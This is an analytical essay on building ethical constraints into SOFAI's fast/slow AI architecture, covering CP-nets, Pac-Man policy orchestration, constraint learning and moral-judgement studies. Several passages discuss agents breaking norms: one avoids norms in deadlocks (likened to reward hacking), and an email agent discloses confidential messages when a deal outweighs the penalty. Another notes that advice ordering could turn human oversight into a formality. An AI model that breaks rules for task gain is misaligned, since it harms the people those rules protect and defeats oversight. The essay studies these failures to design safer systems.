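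They describe two existing methods. One uses CP-nets (conditional preference networks), which are sets of statements such as "if the car is a convertible, I prefer red". One CP-net holds the person's preferences and another holds the ethical priorities. The program then works as follows:

1. It measures the distance between the two rankings of the options.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent follows the preferences.
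3. Otherwise, it goes down the preference ranking until it finds an option that is an acceptable compromise, according to a second threshold.

An experiment in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) found that following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse as measured by the person's own preferences.

The first threshold has a weakness, because two rankings can be similar overall and still differ on which option comes first. Suppose the distance is the share of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. If the preferences put the ethically worst of eight options first and otherwise agree with the ethical ranking, only seven of the 28 pairs differ, a distance of 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 would let the agent follow its preferences and choose the worst option.

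The other method learns from examples. A parent marks films as suitable or unsuitable, and a recommender system learns one policy (a rule for choosing actions) from these examples and another from viewers' ratings. The designer sets how much weight each policy gets. At intermediate settings, a high enough rating may outweigh the parent's objection, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ethical priorities rank above preferences.

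Rossi and Mattei do not settle who should set the boundaries or how a system should adapt to different cultures. They also warn that a system made of ethically bounded parts may not be ethically bounded itself. This warning applies to any architecture that mixes solvers. For example, if a rule allows one risky move per journey and each of two solvers counts only its own moves, the system can make two.

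### System 2 as the ethical supervisor

Rossi and Loreggia connected this work to Kahneman in a two-page summary of a keynote talk, which reports no experiment. They write that in people, System 2 monitors the ethical behaviour of System 1, which would otherwise act only on intuition and subjective preferences. By analogy, a machine could learn preferences from data and reason about ethics with symbolic logic. The logical part would also produce training examples for the learned part. They only ask whether this would be the best arrangement.

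In this sketch, System 2 makes every decision until System 1 has enough examples to take over some of them, whereas SOFAI's fast solver answers first from the start. SOFAI also assigns monitoring to the metacognitive module, so the slow solver does not review fast answers. If a designer put the ethical rules only in the slow solver, that solver could prevent a violation only when the module called it.

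### Pac-Man and the rule against eating ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues built a program that switches between pursuing a goal and following a rule while playing Pac-Man, and described it in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). The team, which included Rossi, Mattei and Campbell, published a journal article on the method in 2019, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*.

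Pac-Man collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Two special capsules let him eat ghosts for a short time. He earns 10 points for a dot, 200 for a ghost and 500 for winning, and he loses 500 if a ghost catches him and 1 for each step. The researchers chose "do not eat ghosts" as the rule, so following it means giving up the 200 points for each ghost. The program had to infer the rule from 100 demonstrations.

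The method has four parts:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the demonstrations to the rewards that would explain them.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses those rewards to train a constraint policy.
3. Reinforcement learning on the game's own points trains a reward policy.
4. An orchestrator learns which of the two policies to use at each step.

The demonstrations came from another program, which the researchers trained with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. They had it act at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The first step clearly recovered the rule, since the largest weight it learned was a penalty for eating ghosts.

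Over 100 games, the constraint policy alone averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while the reward policy alone averaged 1,676 points. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most about 1,370, so the constraint policy earned 93 per cent of that limit. An orchestrator that respected the rule could add only about 100 points, which makes Pac-Man a weak test of whether switching is worthwhile. The researchers favour switching more generally because people who demonstrate a rule may not be good at the task, and their demonstrations may not cover every situation.

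### A trade-off parameter that acts as a switch

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option pays best in which circumstances. After each step, it receives

λ × (learned reward + its expected future value) + (1 − λ) × (game points + their expected future value).

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. The orchestrator should always use the reward policy at 0 and the constraint policy at 1. The researchers trained it for 100 games at each value they tried and tested it on another 100.

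Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower, but almost none when it was above 0.22. The published weights help explain this jump. After rescaling, the learned penalty for eating a ghost is about 930 points, while the game awards 200. Ignoring future effects, the two balance when λ is 200 ÷ (200 + 930), or about 0.18, which is not far from the observed value. The penalty and reward are the same for every ghost, so eating any of them stops being worthwhile at the same λ.

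A designer could easily misread λ. Setting it to 0.2 to give the rule a modest influence would produce an agent that eats as many ghosts as it can, while 0.3 and 0.9 would both produce one that hardly eats any. *MORAL* (2022) notes that policy orchestration needs λ set by hand. It presents a related method that infers the trade-off through active learning, in which the program chooses what feedback to ask for.

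With moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the constraint policy whenever Pac-Man could eat at least one ghost, and the reward policy the rest of the time. An observer can see which policy is in control at each step, and the pattern makes sense because Pac-Man can break the rule only when he can eat a ghost. But the orchestrator's only changing input was the distance to the nearest edible ghost, so the researchers had already picked out the information that shows when the rule matters. In most ethical decisions, noticing that a rule applies is a large part of the difficulty.

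The rule against eating ghosts has no obvious moral content, and Noothigattu and colleagues say they chose it for demonstration. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) can only presume that Pac-Man counts as ethical because he does not eat ghosts. It also discusses a method that puts values in a strict order, so that a lower value matters only when options do equally well on the higher ones. Such an order would be closer to Rossi and Mattei's idea of a priority than a weighted sum is. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks whether ethical agents can avoid reducing all guidance to a single reward. Policy orchestration keeps its two policies separate but does not avoid this reduction, because the orchestrator learns from one combined number.

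This work did not use SOFAI's arbitration, which came later. Both policies are trained in advance and neither deliberates, so there is no split between fast and slow solvers. The orchestrator also chooses a policy before a move is proposed, and it does not use confidence or the time left.

### Learning penalties from demonstrations

In their 2021 paper, Glazier and colleagues applied a similar idea to the constrained grid that SOFAI later used. Their program is given the layout and the ordinary negative reward for each move, but not the penalties. They assume that demonstrators are more likely to follow trajectories with higher rewards, and the program searches for penalties that would explain the demonstrated trajectories.

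The program compares how often the demonstrators used each feature of the grid with how often its current model predicts they would. The 92 features are 81 cells, eight directions and three colours. If, for example, the model predicts 1.5 visits to blue cells per trajectory but the demonstrators average only 0.2, the program raises the penalty for blue and recalculates the predicted visits. It repeats this until the two figures are close.

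The program learns a penalty for each feature, so some of its penalties, such as one for blue cells, still make sense in a new grid, though a penalty for one particular cell may not. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) presents this transfer as one of the method's advantages.

The program can also turn a penalty into a probability that something is forbidden:

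probability = sigmoid((penalty − σ) ÷ σ),

where σ is a combined measure of how much rewards vary in the grids with and without the learned penalties. With no penalty at all, the probability is still 0.27, and it reaches 0.6 when the penalty is about 1.4 times σ. The researchers suggest using this number to judge how confident they can be in a constraint. But the formula does not include the number of demonstrations, so a large penalty inferred from very little evidence gets a high probability too.

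In a grid with hard constraints and moves that always succeed, the method wrongly identified fewer constraints than an earlier method when there were few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the two did about equally well. In random grids with penalties and unreliable moves, errors fell as the number of demonstrations grew.

These tests used up to 100 demonstrations. Even with perfect demonstrators, the method learns little about places nobody has reason to visit. If a penalised cell lies far from every sensible route, an agent will avoid it equally often with or without the penalty. Rules for rare emergencies would be hard to learn this way for the same reason.

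### Attention to the goal and to the rules

Glazier and colleagues then used MDFT, which later became SOFAI's slow solver, to weigh the learned penalties against the goal. They tried 11 settings, ranging from all attention on the penalties to all attention on the goal, and generated 200 trajectories per setting on each of 100 grids.

Besides path length, penalties and violations, the researchers measured how closely the trajectories resembled those of the best policy for the constrained grid. MDFT came closer than a weighted average of the two policies, especially when the constraints had more weight. The researchers suggest that MDFT then considers only the constraints at most steps, while in an average the goal weakens the constraints' influence on every choice.

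MDFT chose every move, and there was no metacognitive module. The researchers mention a "meta-cognitive agent to arbitrate" between fast and slow agents only as work in progress.

### What makes a grid decision moral

*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) gives the same kind of task an ethical interpretation. It treats a penalty on an action as a deontological rule about what an agent may do, such as "don't kill". It treats a penalty on a cell or a colour as a consequentialist policy about which outcomes to avoid, such as situations "where people are in danger". In a driving example, going the wrong way down a street breaks a rule about actions, driving on the pavement breaks one about places, and using a bus lane breaks one about a type of place.

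The labels cover important kinds of ethical rules, but the model treats them all the same way. It turns both a constrained direction and a constrained cell into numbers that it weighs against reaching the goal. Many deontologists would object to this for a rule such as "don't kill", because they think some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Loreggia and colleagues do define a hard version, in which an agent may never break a constraint, but their agent looks for trade-offs. That approach suits a speed limit, which a driver might break in an emergency, better than a ban on killing.

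The study's main advance was to compare the model with people, which the 2021 grid work had not done. Loreggia and colleagues collected trajectories from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and report that MDFT imitated these trajectories much better than the other methods did. This makes MDFT a more credible model of human choices in the SOFAI experiments. The result applies to MDFT on its own, though, because this study did not use SOFAI's arbitration either.

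A model that imitates people accurately breaks the rules about as often as they do. Loreggia and colleagues want this accuracy so that a machine can predict when someone is about to make an unethical choice and warn them. A model that behaved better than people would make worse predictions. An agent that acts on its own would need a standard other than accurate imitation.

### When people think a rule has an exception

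In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), including Rossi, Mattei and Loreggia, studied moral judgments more directly. They started from the problem that rigid rules can forbid acceptable actions. For example, few people would apply a ban on vehicles in a park to an ambulance, even though the wording seems to cover it.

In their explanation, Kahneman's System 1 applies the rule, and System 2 can work out that the rule has an exception, by considering the consequences or by asking whether the people concerned would agree. One form of the second test is universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing.

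The researchers asked people about jumping a queue. They recruited 407 participants on Mechanical Turk in 2020 and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom. In one of the 25 scenarios, a customer wants to ask the deli cashier for a new spoon without waiting.

Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the person doing it and the people waiting, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half gave the ratings first and half gave their judgments first, so the researchers could check whether the order affected the answers.

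The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that people might not weigh consequences but just apply a more precise rule, such as "no jumping the queue if you want the main service". Under that rule, the customer with the spoon could go ahead because he is not buying anything. The researchers therefore recorded for each scenario whether the person wanted the main service.

### A model with both routes to a judgment

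Awad and colleagues represent these judgments with SEP-nets, an extension of CP-nets. An ordinary CP-net could say that John never lets anyone ahead of him at the airport, and that elsewhere he does so only if he is on time. A SEP-net adds variables for the evaluations a person makes along the way, such as how long the delay would be. It has three kinds of variable:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for jumping the queue.
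- Evaluation variables hold estimates of the consequences.
- Preference variables hold the judgment.

The model treats a judgment as System 1 thinking if it depends directly on the scenario, and as System 2 thinking if it depends on the evaluations.

The researchers report that their SEP-net predicted participants' judgments better than most of the standard machine-learning methods they tried. This supports including evaluations in the model, but it is weaker evidence about fast and slow thinking, because two people can both answer "yes" to the question about the spoon, one because of a familiar exception and the other after considering the delay.

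SEP-nets contain both routes but, unlike SOFAI, have no separate module that assesses a quick answer and triggers further reasoning if needed. Instead, the links between variables determine which variables affect a judgment.

The queue study also gives slow thinking a different role than Rossi and Loreggia's sketch does. In the sketch, System 1 follows a person's own preferences, and System 2 makes sure that the result is ethical. In the study, System 1 already applies the moral rule, and System 2 finds reasons to set it aside. More slow thinking would therefore tend to produce more rule-following in the sketch and more exceptions in the study. A designer who wants SOFAI to use more slow thinking on ethical questions would first have to decide which solver holds the rules and whether the other one may override them.

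### SOFAI's grid as an ethical test

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano and colleagues link metacognition to values, writing that people's flexible thinking helps them "achieve value alignment", often by overriding their impulses. But neither of the article's two applications involves an explicitly moral decision.

Whether the full architecture has been tested on an ethical task therefore depends partly on what counts as one. SOFAI's grid has penalties on moves and cells, like the grid in *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*. If the penalties represent ethical rules in that study, they could also do so in SOFAI's, and the fall in violations at high risk aversion would be a result about ethics. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe the constraints simply as penalties when they introduce the task, and do not make that claim there.

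The results would also look less reassuring if the constraints represented ethical rules. Even at its most cautious setting, SOFAI broke an average of one or two constraints per trajectory, which might be tolerable for rules about bus lanes but not for a rule against killing.

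## Whether the arbitration criteria carry over to ethical constraints

SOFAI's researchers suggest that metacognition could help an AI system act on human values. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has an impulse to eat a large piece of cake. System 2 holds the knowledge that so much sugar is unhealthy, and metacognition can often use that knowledge to override the impulse. People can therefore act on "values and goals that are not yet embedded in our automatic reactions".

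For machines, the argument is strongest when a value is new or missing from the training data. A fast solver repeats the patterns in its data, and retraining it takes time and money. If a separate module can stop the fast solver from repeating a bad pattern and pass the problem to a solver that reasons from explicit values, the system can apply a value as soon as someone writes it down. In Brodsky's article, Rossi says that keeping metacognition separate "puts alignment within reach".

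For this to work, the module has to call the slow solver whenever a value is at stake, and the slow solver has to respect that value. Both are easy in the cake example, because the person notices the temptation before the first bite and already knows why to resist it. SOFAI's module has only the criteria from its other tasks, and its designers chose those criteria to detect poor performance.

### Confidence and the violation record

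SOFAI's confidence in a move can stay high even when the move is likely to break a rule, which limits its use as an ethical signal. In the grid formula, Ganapini and colleagues calculate confidence from how often SOFAI chooses a move and how steady the move's rewards are. Suppose SOFAI usually leaves a certain cell in a forbidden direction and loses exactly 54 points each time. Because the rewards never vary, its confidence in that move is practically 1, even though the move breaks a rule every time.

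The probability a language model assigns to its answer is another kind of confidence. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one of the two. When the claim favoured the wrong answer, the models reversed 19.3 per cent of the initially correct answers with a probability above 0.9 on factual questions, and 41.2 per cent on moral ones.

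High confidence was therefore a weaker sign of a stable answer on moral questions. But the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are no longer current, and they agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions, about the same as guessing. The result is weak evidence about models that can answer such questions well.

The fast solver's record of violations is closer to what an ethical constraint needs, because it counts broken rules directly, but it includes only the violations that are detected. In the grid, every violation is detected and incurs a 50-point deduction. Outside the grid, suppose a fast solver breaks a rule in 40 per cent of its moves and the system detects a quarter of these violations. The record then shows 90 per cent clean moves instead of 60. At a risk aversion of 0.8, an accurate record would make the module consider the slow solver, while the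 inaccurate one lets a confident fast move pass the trust test.

The record has three more weaknesses, even with perfect detection:

- It averages over all situations. If the fast solver breaks a rule at the same cell on every ten-move journey and makes no other mistakes, its record is 90 per cent clean. At a risk aversion of 0.8, that record never triggers the slow solver, even at the cell where the solver always fails.
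- It counts all violations equally, so one grave violation in a thousand moves leaves a record of 99.9 per cent.
- It blames the solver that makes the final move. The fast solver may walk into a position where every exit breaks a rule. If the module then calls the slow solver, the violation leaves the fast solver's record untouched.

Something like the last case has occurred in other systems. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses an agent that broke norms in deadlocks it could have avoided. The paper treats this as norm avoidance, compares that tendency to reward hacking, and argues that researchers have mostly failed to detect it. A record of single moves would miss the earlier choices that led to the deadlock. Lower rewards later in the trajectory might eventually steer the fast solver away from those choices, but only after repeated violations.

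### Scores that favour the violation

The module also considers using the slow solver when a trajectory's reward so far is worse than usual. This check reveals a broken constraint only if the penalty stands out from the other losses. Suppose the average reward at a cell is −80, which puts the threshold at −76. A trajectory that has made five moves and broken one constraint has a reward of −70, so it doesn't trigger the slow solver. One that has made 20 moves without a violation has a reward of −80, so it does. The check can also detect a violation only after it happens, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm.

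The comparison of expected gain and cost is based on predicted results, but it treats breaking a constraint only as a loss of points. Suppose the fast solver proposes a shortcut that reaches the goal in three moves and breaks one constraint, while the slow solver's route would take 13 more moves and break none. The extra moves lose 52 points and the violation loses 50, so the shortcut scores two points higher.

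| Route | Moves | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3 | 1 | −52 |
| Detour | 16 | 0 | −54 |

The expected gain from calling the slow solver is −2, so the module keeps the fast move, which is the correct choice by its criteria but breaks the rule. With the gain measured in raw points, even a reflection term at its maximum of 1 could not change that choice.

Higher risk aversion increases the penalty in this comparison. If the penalty doubled to 100 points, the slow solver would win, but a detour of 26 extra moves would reverse the result again. Such long detours should be rare on a nine-by-nine grid. In a task where the gains have no such limit, a designer can't choose a penalty certain to exceed them all.

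Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, make a general version of this argument about AI systems that learn from rewards. They say that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh and which applies only when training detects a violation. Their example is an agent that negotiates by email and must keep messages confidential. If disclosure only carries a penalty, a valuable enough deal makes disclosure the better choice. Drawing on the philosophers Joseph Raz and Robert Nozick, they say that a real norm of confidentiality would exclude closing the deal as a reason to disclose, not merely outweigh it.

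SOFAI's gain comparison cannot exclude a reason from the decision. It combines path length and broken rules into a single reward, so a move saved by breaking a rule always counts in favour of breaking it, if only by 4 points.

### Deadlines and random choices

The time check comes before the gain comparison and does not use risk aversion. Suppose SOFAI chose once for a whole route, as it does in planning, with 100 milliseconds left. The grid's slow solver averaged 236 milliseconds for a complete trajectory, which is 2.36 times the time left. The limit is 1, so SOFAI would keep the fast answer at any level of risk aversion.

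In the published grid, SOFAI chooses between its solvers at every move, and a slow move takes about 20 milliseconds. A budget of 100 milliseconds allows four slow moves, but the slow solver takes 11.5 moves on average to complete a journey. Once the budget is used up, the fast solver makes every remaining move, regardless of which rules apply.

The time check makes sense if a late answer is worthless and a poor one is better than none. When an ethical constraint applies, the fast answer may lead to the worst outcome. Some of the highest-stakes decisions, such as how a car should avoid a pedestrian, also leave the least time.

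Random choices cause a smaller problem in arbitration than in the fast solver. With the settings of the earlier worked example, a random choice would keep the fast move in one of every hundred decisions that get past the time check, and in none if risk aversion were 1.

The fast solver proposes some moves at random, whatever the level of risk aversion. In the version that gave SOFAI its best reward, a quarter of the fast solver's proposals were random, and half of the directions in those grids were forbidden. At least one proposal in eight from the middle of the grid would therefore have broken a rule by chance, though the module can reject such proposals.

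The grid's fast solver also learns the rules by exploring. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI as learning the constraints by trial and error. A system can learn this way that driving in a bus lane brings a fine, but it should not learn the rule against killing by breaking it.

### Recognising when the stakes are high

Risk aversion is the criterion with the clearest ethical meaning, since it represents how serious an error would be. But the designer sets it by hand, and a single value covers every rule in the task. The system therefore takes too little care over serious rules if the value is low and spends time on trivial ones if it is high.

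A system could instead set risk aversion for each decision. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, tested two signals that might help, the stakes and how unusual the situation is. They use a contractualist standard, under which an action is right if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. A system can approximate that agreement by following a rule, which takes little computation, or by simulating a negotiation between those people, which takes more.

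The researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face. One concerns opening a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator whom the agent cannot reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating the negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, everyone benefits if the agent breaks the rule. The researchers gave four models different instructions:

- When told to follow rules, the models used few tokens. They did well on easy cases but badly on hard ones.
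- When told to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always correct, but they used the most tokens.
- When told to choose a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, they mostly used rules for easy cases and negotiation for hard ones. Accuracy was high, at a moderate cost.

This is the closest published parallel to SOFAI's arbitration on explicitly moral cases. It suggests that a model can often recognise when a moral question needs more thought. But the researchers wrote both the cases and the answers, and in every hard case the right answer was to break the rule. A model could therefore score well by treating unusual cases as exceptions. The set doesn't test whether a model would keep a rule in an unusual, high-stakes case despite a tempting argument for breaking it.

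The 2022 rule counted past moves from a cell, which gave a rough measure of how unusual a situation was. That count would be worth restoring in a version of SOFAI that handles ethical constraints.

Setting risk aversion by context would not be enough on its own, because even when it is set to 1, the module keeps the fast solver's move if time is short or the expected gain is too small. In the grid test at that setting, SOFAI still broke an average of 0.94 constraints per trajectory by the published count, or about 1.9 as inferred from the rewards. The module would also have to change the later steps of its rule when it recognises a moral situation.

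### What a checker can test

A checker avoids many of these problems because it tests the proposed answer instead of relying on past rewards. In graph colouring, it needs only the edges and the colours. To check an ethical rule in the same way, a program would need a definition that covers every form a violation can take.

The confidentiality norm shows how hard this can be. Baum and colleagues point out that it covers forwarding, quoting, paraphrasing and attaching a message. A program can easily block forwarding, but detecting a paraphrase requires judging what a sentence reveals, and a language model can get that judgment wrong.

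Sometimes the wording of a rule is misleading. Levine and colleagues discuss a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car carrying medical staff may be allowed to enter, while an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend may not. A checker that considers only the vehicle type would get both cases wrong.

The evaluators that Rossi proposes, which would compare answers with an organisation's policies and ethical standards, could therefore vary widely in quality. An evaluator could check a rule such as "do not include customer account numbers" almost exactly. But the evaluator for "treat customers fairly" would be another model, and the module would have to estimate how reliable its judgements are.

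### Calling the slow solver is not enough

Even if the module always detected that a rule was at stake and called the slow solver, the system would be only as ethical as that solver. In the grid, the slow solver alone broke as many as 2.62 constraints per trajectory on average. Some of these violations were probably unavoidable, but the solver's design also permits avoidable ones.

MDFT, the slow solver's choice model, evaluates moves at each step by either the constraints or progress towards the goal. If it uses the goal 70 per cent of the time, then in about a third of decisions (0.7³, or 34 per cent) none of the first three steps will use the constraints. When a move reaches the threshold within those steps, the solver makes it without having checked whether it breaks a constraint.

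Attention also shifts towards the goal when a trajectory runs longer than average, so an agent that has taken a long detour to respect one rule becomes more likely to break the next. This is undesirable in a solver that is supposed to protect values, though it may be a realistic model of human impatience.

The rules affect the slow solver only through penalties, which feed into the Q-learning scores it weighs. Penalties can be an unreliable way to teach a rule. *NormGym* (2026) tests a neural-network version of Q-learning on tasks with an unstated norm. The table gives results on a familiar layout for two types of network. "Joint success" means completing the task while respecting the norm.

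| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| CNN | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| CNN | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

With penalties, the agents completed very few tasks, though about three-quarters of those they completed also respected the norm. The penalties seem to have done more to discourage the agents from finishing tasks than to teach them a permitted way to finish. The test removed the penalties for breaking norms and for collisions together, so it can't separate their effects. SOFAI's slow solver has an easier problem than these agents, because its scores come from the same small grid it has to cross.

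Replacing MDFT with a reasoning model would not guarantee compliance either. Kim and Flanigan found that asking models to write out their reasoning made their answers to moral questions more likely to change under both helpful and misleading pressure. It did not make the models better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

The *Communications of the ACM* article also proposes that slow solvers could give a language model information about values, either as explicit knowledge in its prompt or as data for further training. This would help when the model lacks the relevant rule. But Baum and colleagues argue that a model can have a rule in its context without being governed by it, because training still determines how the model uses the text. Something would therefore have to check the answer the language model gives after receiving the slow solver's advice.

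### Rules that people do weigh

A defender of SOFAI could reply that people also weigh moral rules against the consequences of following them. Drivers exceed the speed limit to get an injured person to hospital, and most people would excuse them. In the queue study by Awad and colleagues, participants accepted some kinds of queue-jumping. If people make such trade-offs, an agent that never did would follow a cruder morality than ours.

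Levine and colleagues explain why exceptions to rules can be right by treating many rules as convenient summaries of what people would agree to. For example, a ban on noise after 10 pm protects neighbours who want to sleep. If all the neighbours have been invited to a New Year's Eve party and agree to it, enforcing the ban protects nobody. A system that takes the rule's purpose into account can allow the party, while a simple hard constraint would forbid it.

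The reply works well for rules of this kind, including those about queues, noise, parking and minor uses of other people's property. Violations do limited harm, those affected can often consent, and people broadly accept exceptions. Baum and colleagues also accept that a speed limit can work as a price.

The arbitration criteria don't carry over to rules against fraud or killing, or to many duties of confidentiality, when the reason for breaking them is the agent's own task. These rules are not always absolute. A doctor may break a confidence to prevent serious harm to someone else, but not to finish work earlier. Only some reasons can justify breaking such a rule, so an agent should neither always obey it nor weigh every reason for breaking it.

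SOFAI's grid would be a poor model even of the consequentialist objection that enough good consequences can justify breaking any rule. A consequentialist weighs the effects on everyone, while the grid weighs a violation against the length of the agent's own path. The designer chose the 50-point penalty to encourage short paths with few violations, and it does not measure harm to anyone.

Levine and colleagues' formula for choosing a method shows what a different measure could look like. It is similar in form to SOFAI's test of gain against cost, since the agent picks the method m that maximises

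E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − cost(m)],

where each Δu is one affected person's gain from the resulting action, compared with no cooperation. The gains are multiplied, so nobody's share can be ignored. If two people gain 5 points each, the product is 25. If one gains 12 and the other nothing, the product is 0, although the sum is higher. An agent using this formula could break a rule when everyone benefits but would have no reason to do so when only one person does. Like SOFAI's rule, though, it subtracts the cost of thinking from a quantity in different units, so someone still has to decide how much computation a given benefit is worth.

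### Removing forbidden actions

Baum and colleagues recommend making it impossible to break the rules that no task gain should outweigh. In the grid, a program could delete forbidden moves from the list before either solver chooses. The 16-move detour would then be the only option, and MDFT could weigh speed against the remaining penalties without risking a violation of the hard rule.

Baum and colleagues say that a norm would escape their argument if something outside the trained policy enforced it and nothing the policy can write could affect that enforcement. SOFAI's structure suits this, because a separate module could enforce the norm. SOFAI's current criteria give only partial protection, though, because most of them depend on past rewards and on records that the solvers' own moves create.

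The check would also have to cover both solvers. In the grid's pseudo-code, the module returns the slow solver's move unchecked. The 2023 planning procedure counts a slow plan as fully correct, and SOFAI-LM treats the reasoning model's answer as final. These shortcuts are reasonable when the planner is reliable, but an ethical version would need to check every action immediately before carrying it out. Levine and colleagues expect that checking a proposed action against a specific rule will usually take less computation than assessing all its consequences.

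Hard constraints are more difficult to enforce when actions can go wrong. One grid move in ten goes astray, so each forbidden neighbouring cell adds a risk of about 1.4 per cent (0.1 ÷ 7) to a move towards any other neighbour. With 18 penalised cells, nearly nine in ten permitted cells away from the edge have at least one forbidden neighbour. A check that allowed no risk would therefore block movement almost everywhere.

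The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable probability of violation, so even a hard rule involves some weighing. A fixed limit is still better than a penalty, because it stays the same however much the agent would gain by exceeding it. If the designer set it at 2 per cent for each move, for example, the agent could not take a 3 per cent risk, however much distance a shortcut would save.

A designer could also keep a score but rank the rule strictly above the task. Baum and colleagues agree that this would prevent a task gain from outweighing the rule, but they object that it also fixes the order of priority in every context. The agent therefore couldn't break a confidence to save a life unless the designer had ranked those two rules as well.

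### Safe defaults and safer exploration

If some actions are unavailable, the system needs a fallback for when no permitted action remains or time runs out. The agent in the grid has none. It has to keep moving until it reaches the goal, and it loses points with every move. Baum and colleagues use the term "goal pressure" for rewarding a system only when it finishes a task, with no credit for honestly reporting that the task is impossible. They expect that lowering this pressure would make violations rarer but would not eliminate them.

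For SOFAI, a designer could add an action such as "stop and report" and make it the default whenever the slow solver can't finish in time. This would lower task success, especially under tight deadlines. Stopping may be the right default for a program that sends emails, but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger, so a designer would need to choose the default for each setting. In some dilemmas, every option breaks a rule.

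The system could also keep the slow solver running continuously or at a fixed rate, which *System Switch* (2026) reports that agents do in environments that keep changing while the agent computes. A recent assessment from the slow solver would then be available when the fast solver proposed a move. But this would use much of the computing time that SOFAI aims to save, and the assessment may be out of date if the situation has just changed.

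A list of forbidden actions makes it easier for the system to explore safely. The fast solver can choose at random among the permitted moves, or practise in a simulation where violations harm nobody. Both approaches fail for rules missing from the list or the simulation, so the system still needs to be cautious in unfamiliar situations.

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes that a deliberative system train the fast one. The deliberative system would work through moral arguments in advance, within universal limits that local values could not override. The fast model would learn from the results, which would reduce the need to learn by breaking rules. The deliberative system could later reconstruct the reasons for a fast decision, but if the fast model has generalised wrongly, those reasons may justify a decision that it reached in another way.

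### Asking a person

SOFAI's researchers have also considered when a machine should leave a decision to a person. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes FASCAI (Fast and Slow Collaborative AI). Its controller compares the machine's confidence and record on similar problems with the person's record, then chooses how the two should work together.

| Machine's confidence | Machine has the better record | Person has the better record |
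|---|---|---|
| Low | Person decides, sees the machine's advice and may reconsider | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Machine gives its advice first, then the person decides | Person decides, then chooses whether to see the advice |
| High | Machine decides alone | Person decides, sees the machine's advice and may reconsider |

The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and to trust automated advice too readily. Asking for the person's own decision first should make their judgment more independent. FASCAI uses the opposite order at medium confidence, where the machine has the better record, to encourage people to accept its advice. For a moral decision, this could turn human oversight into a formality. FASCAI is a proposal, and the paper lists the strength of the anchoring effect among the questions still to test.

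The table relies on the same two signals as SOFAI's first check, so it has the same weakness. A machine that is confidently wrong about a rule and has a good record on ordinary tasks would decide alone. The researchers allow for this by letting designers rule out autonomous decisions in high-risk settings, such as those the European AI Act identifies. Such a ban can cover a whole area of work, such as medical treatment, but it does not help the system notice an unexpected moral problem in a routine task.

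Referring a decision to a person also takes far longer than running a slow solver, so the system needs a safe default while it waits. People can answer only a limited number of questions. If SOFAI had consulted someone each time it called the slow solver in the main grid experiment, it would have asked roughly three questions per journey of nine or ten moves.
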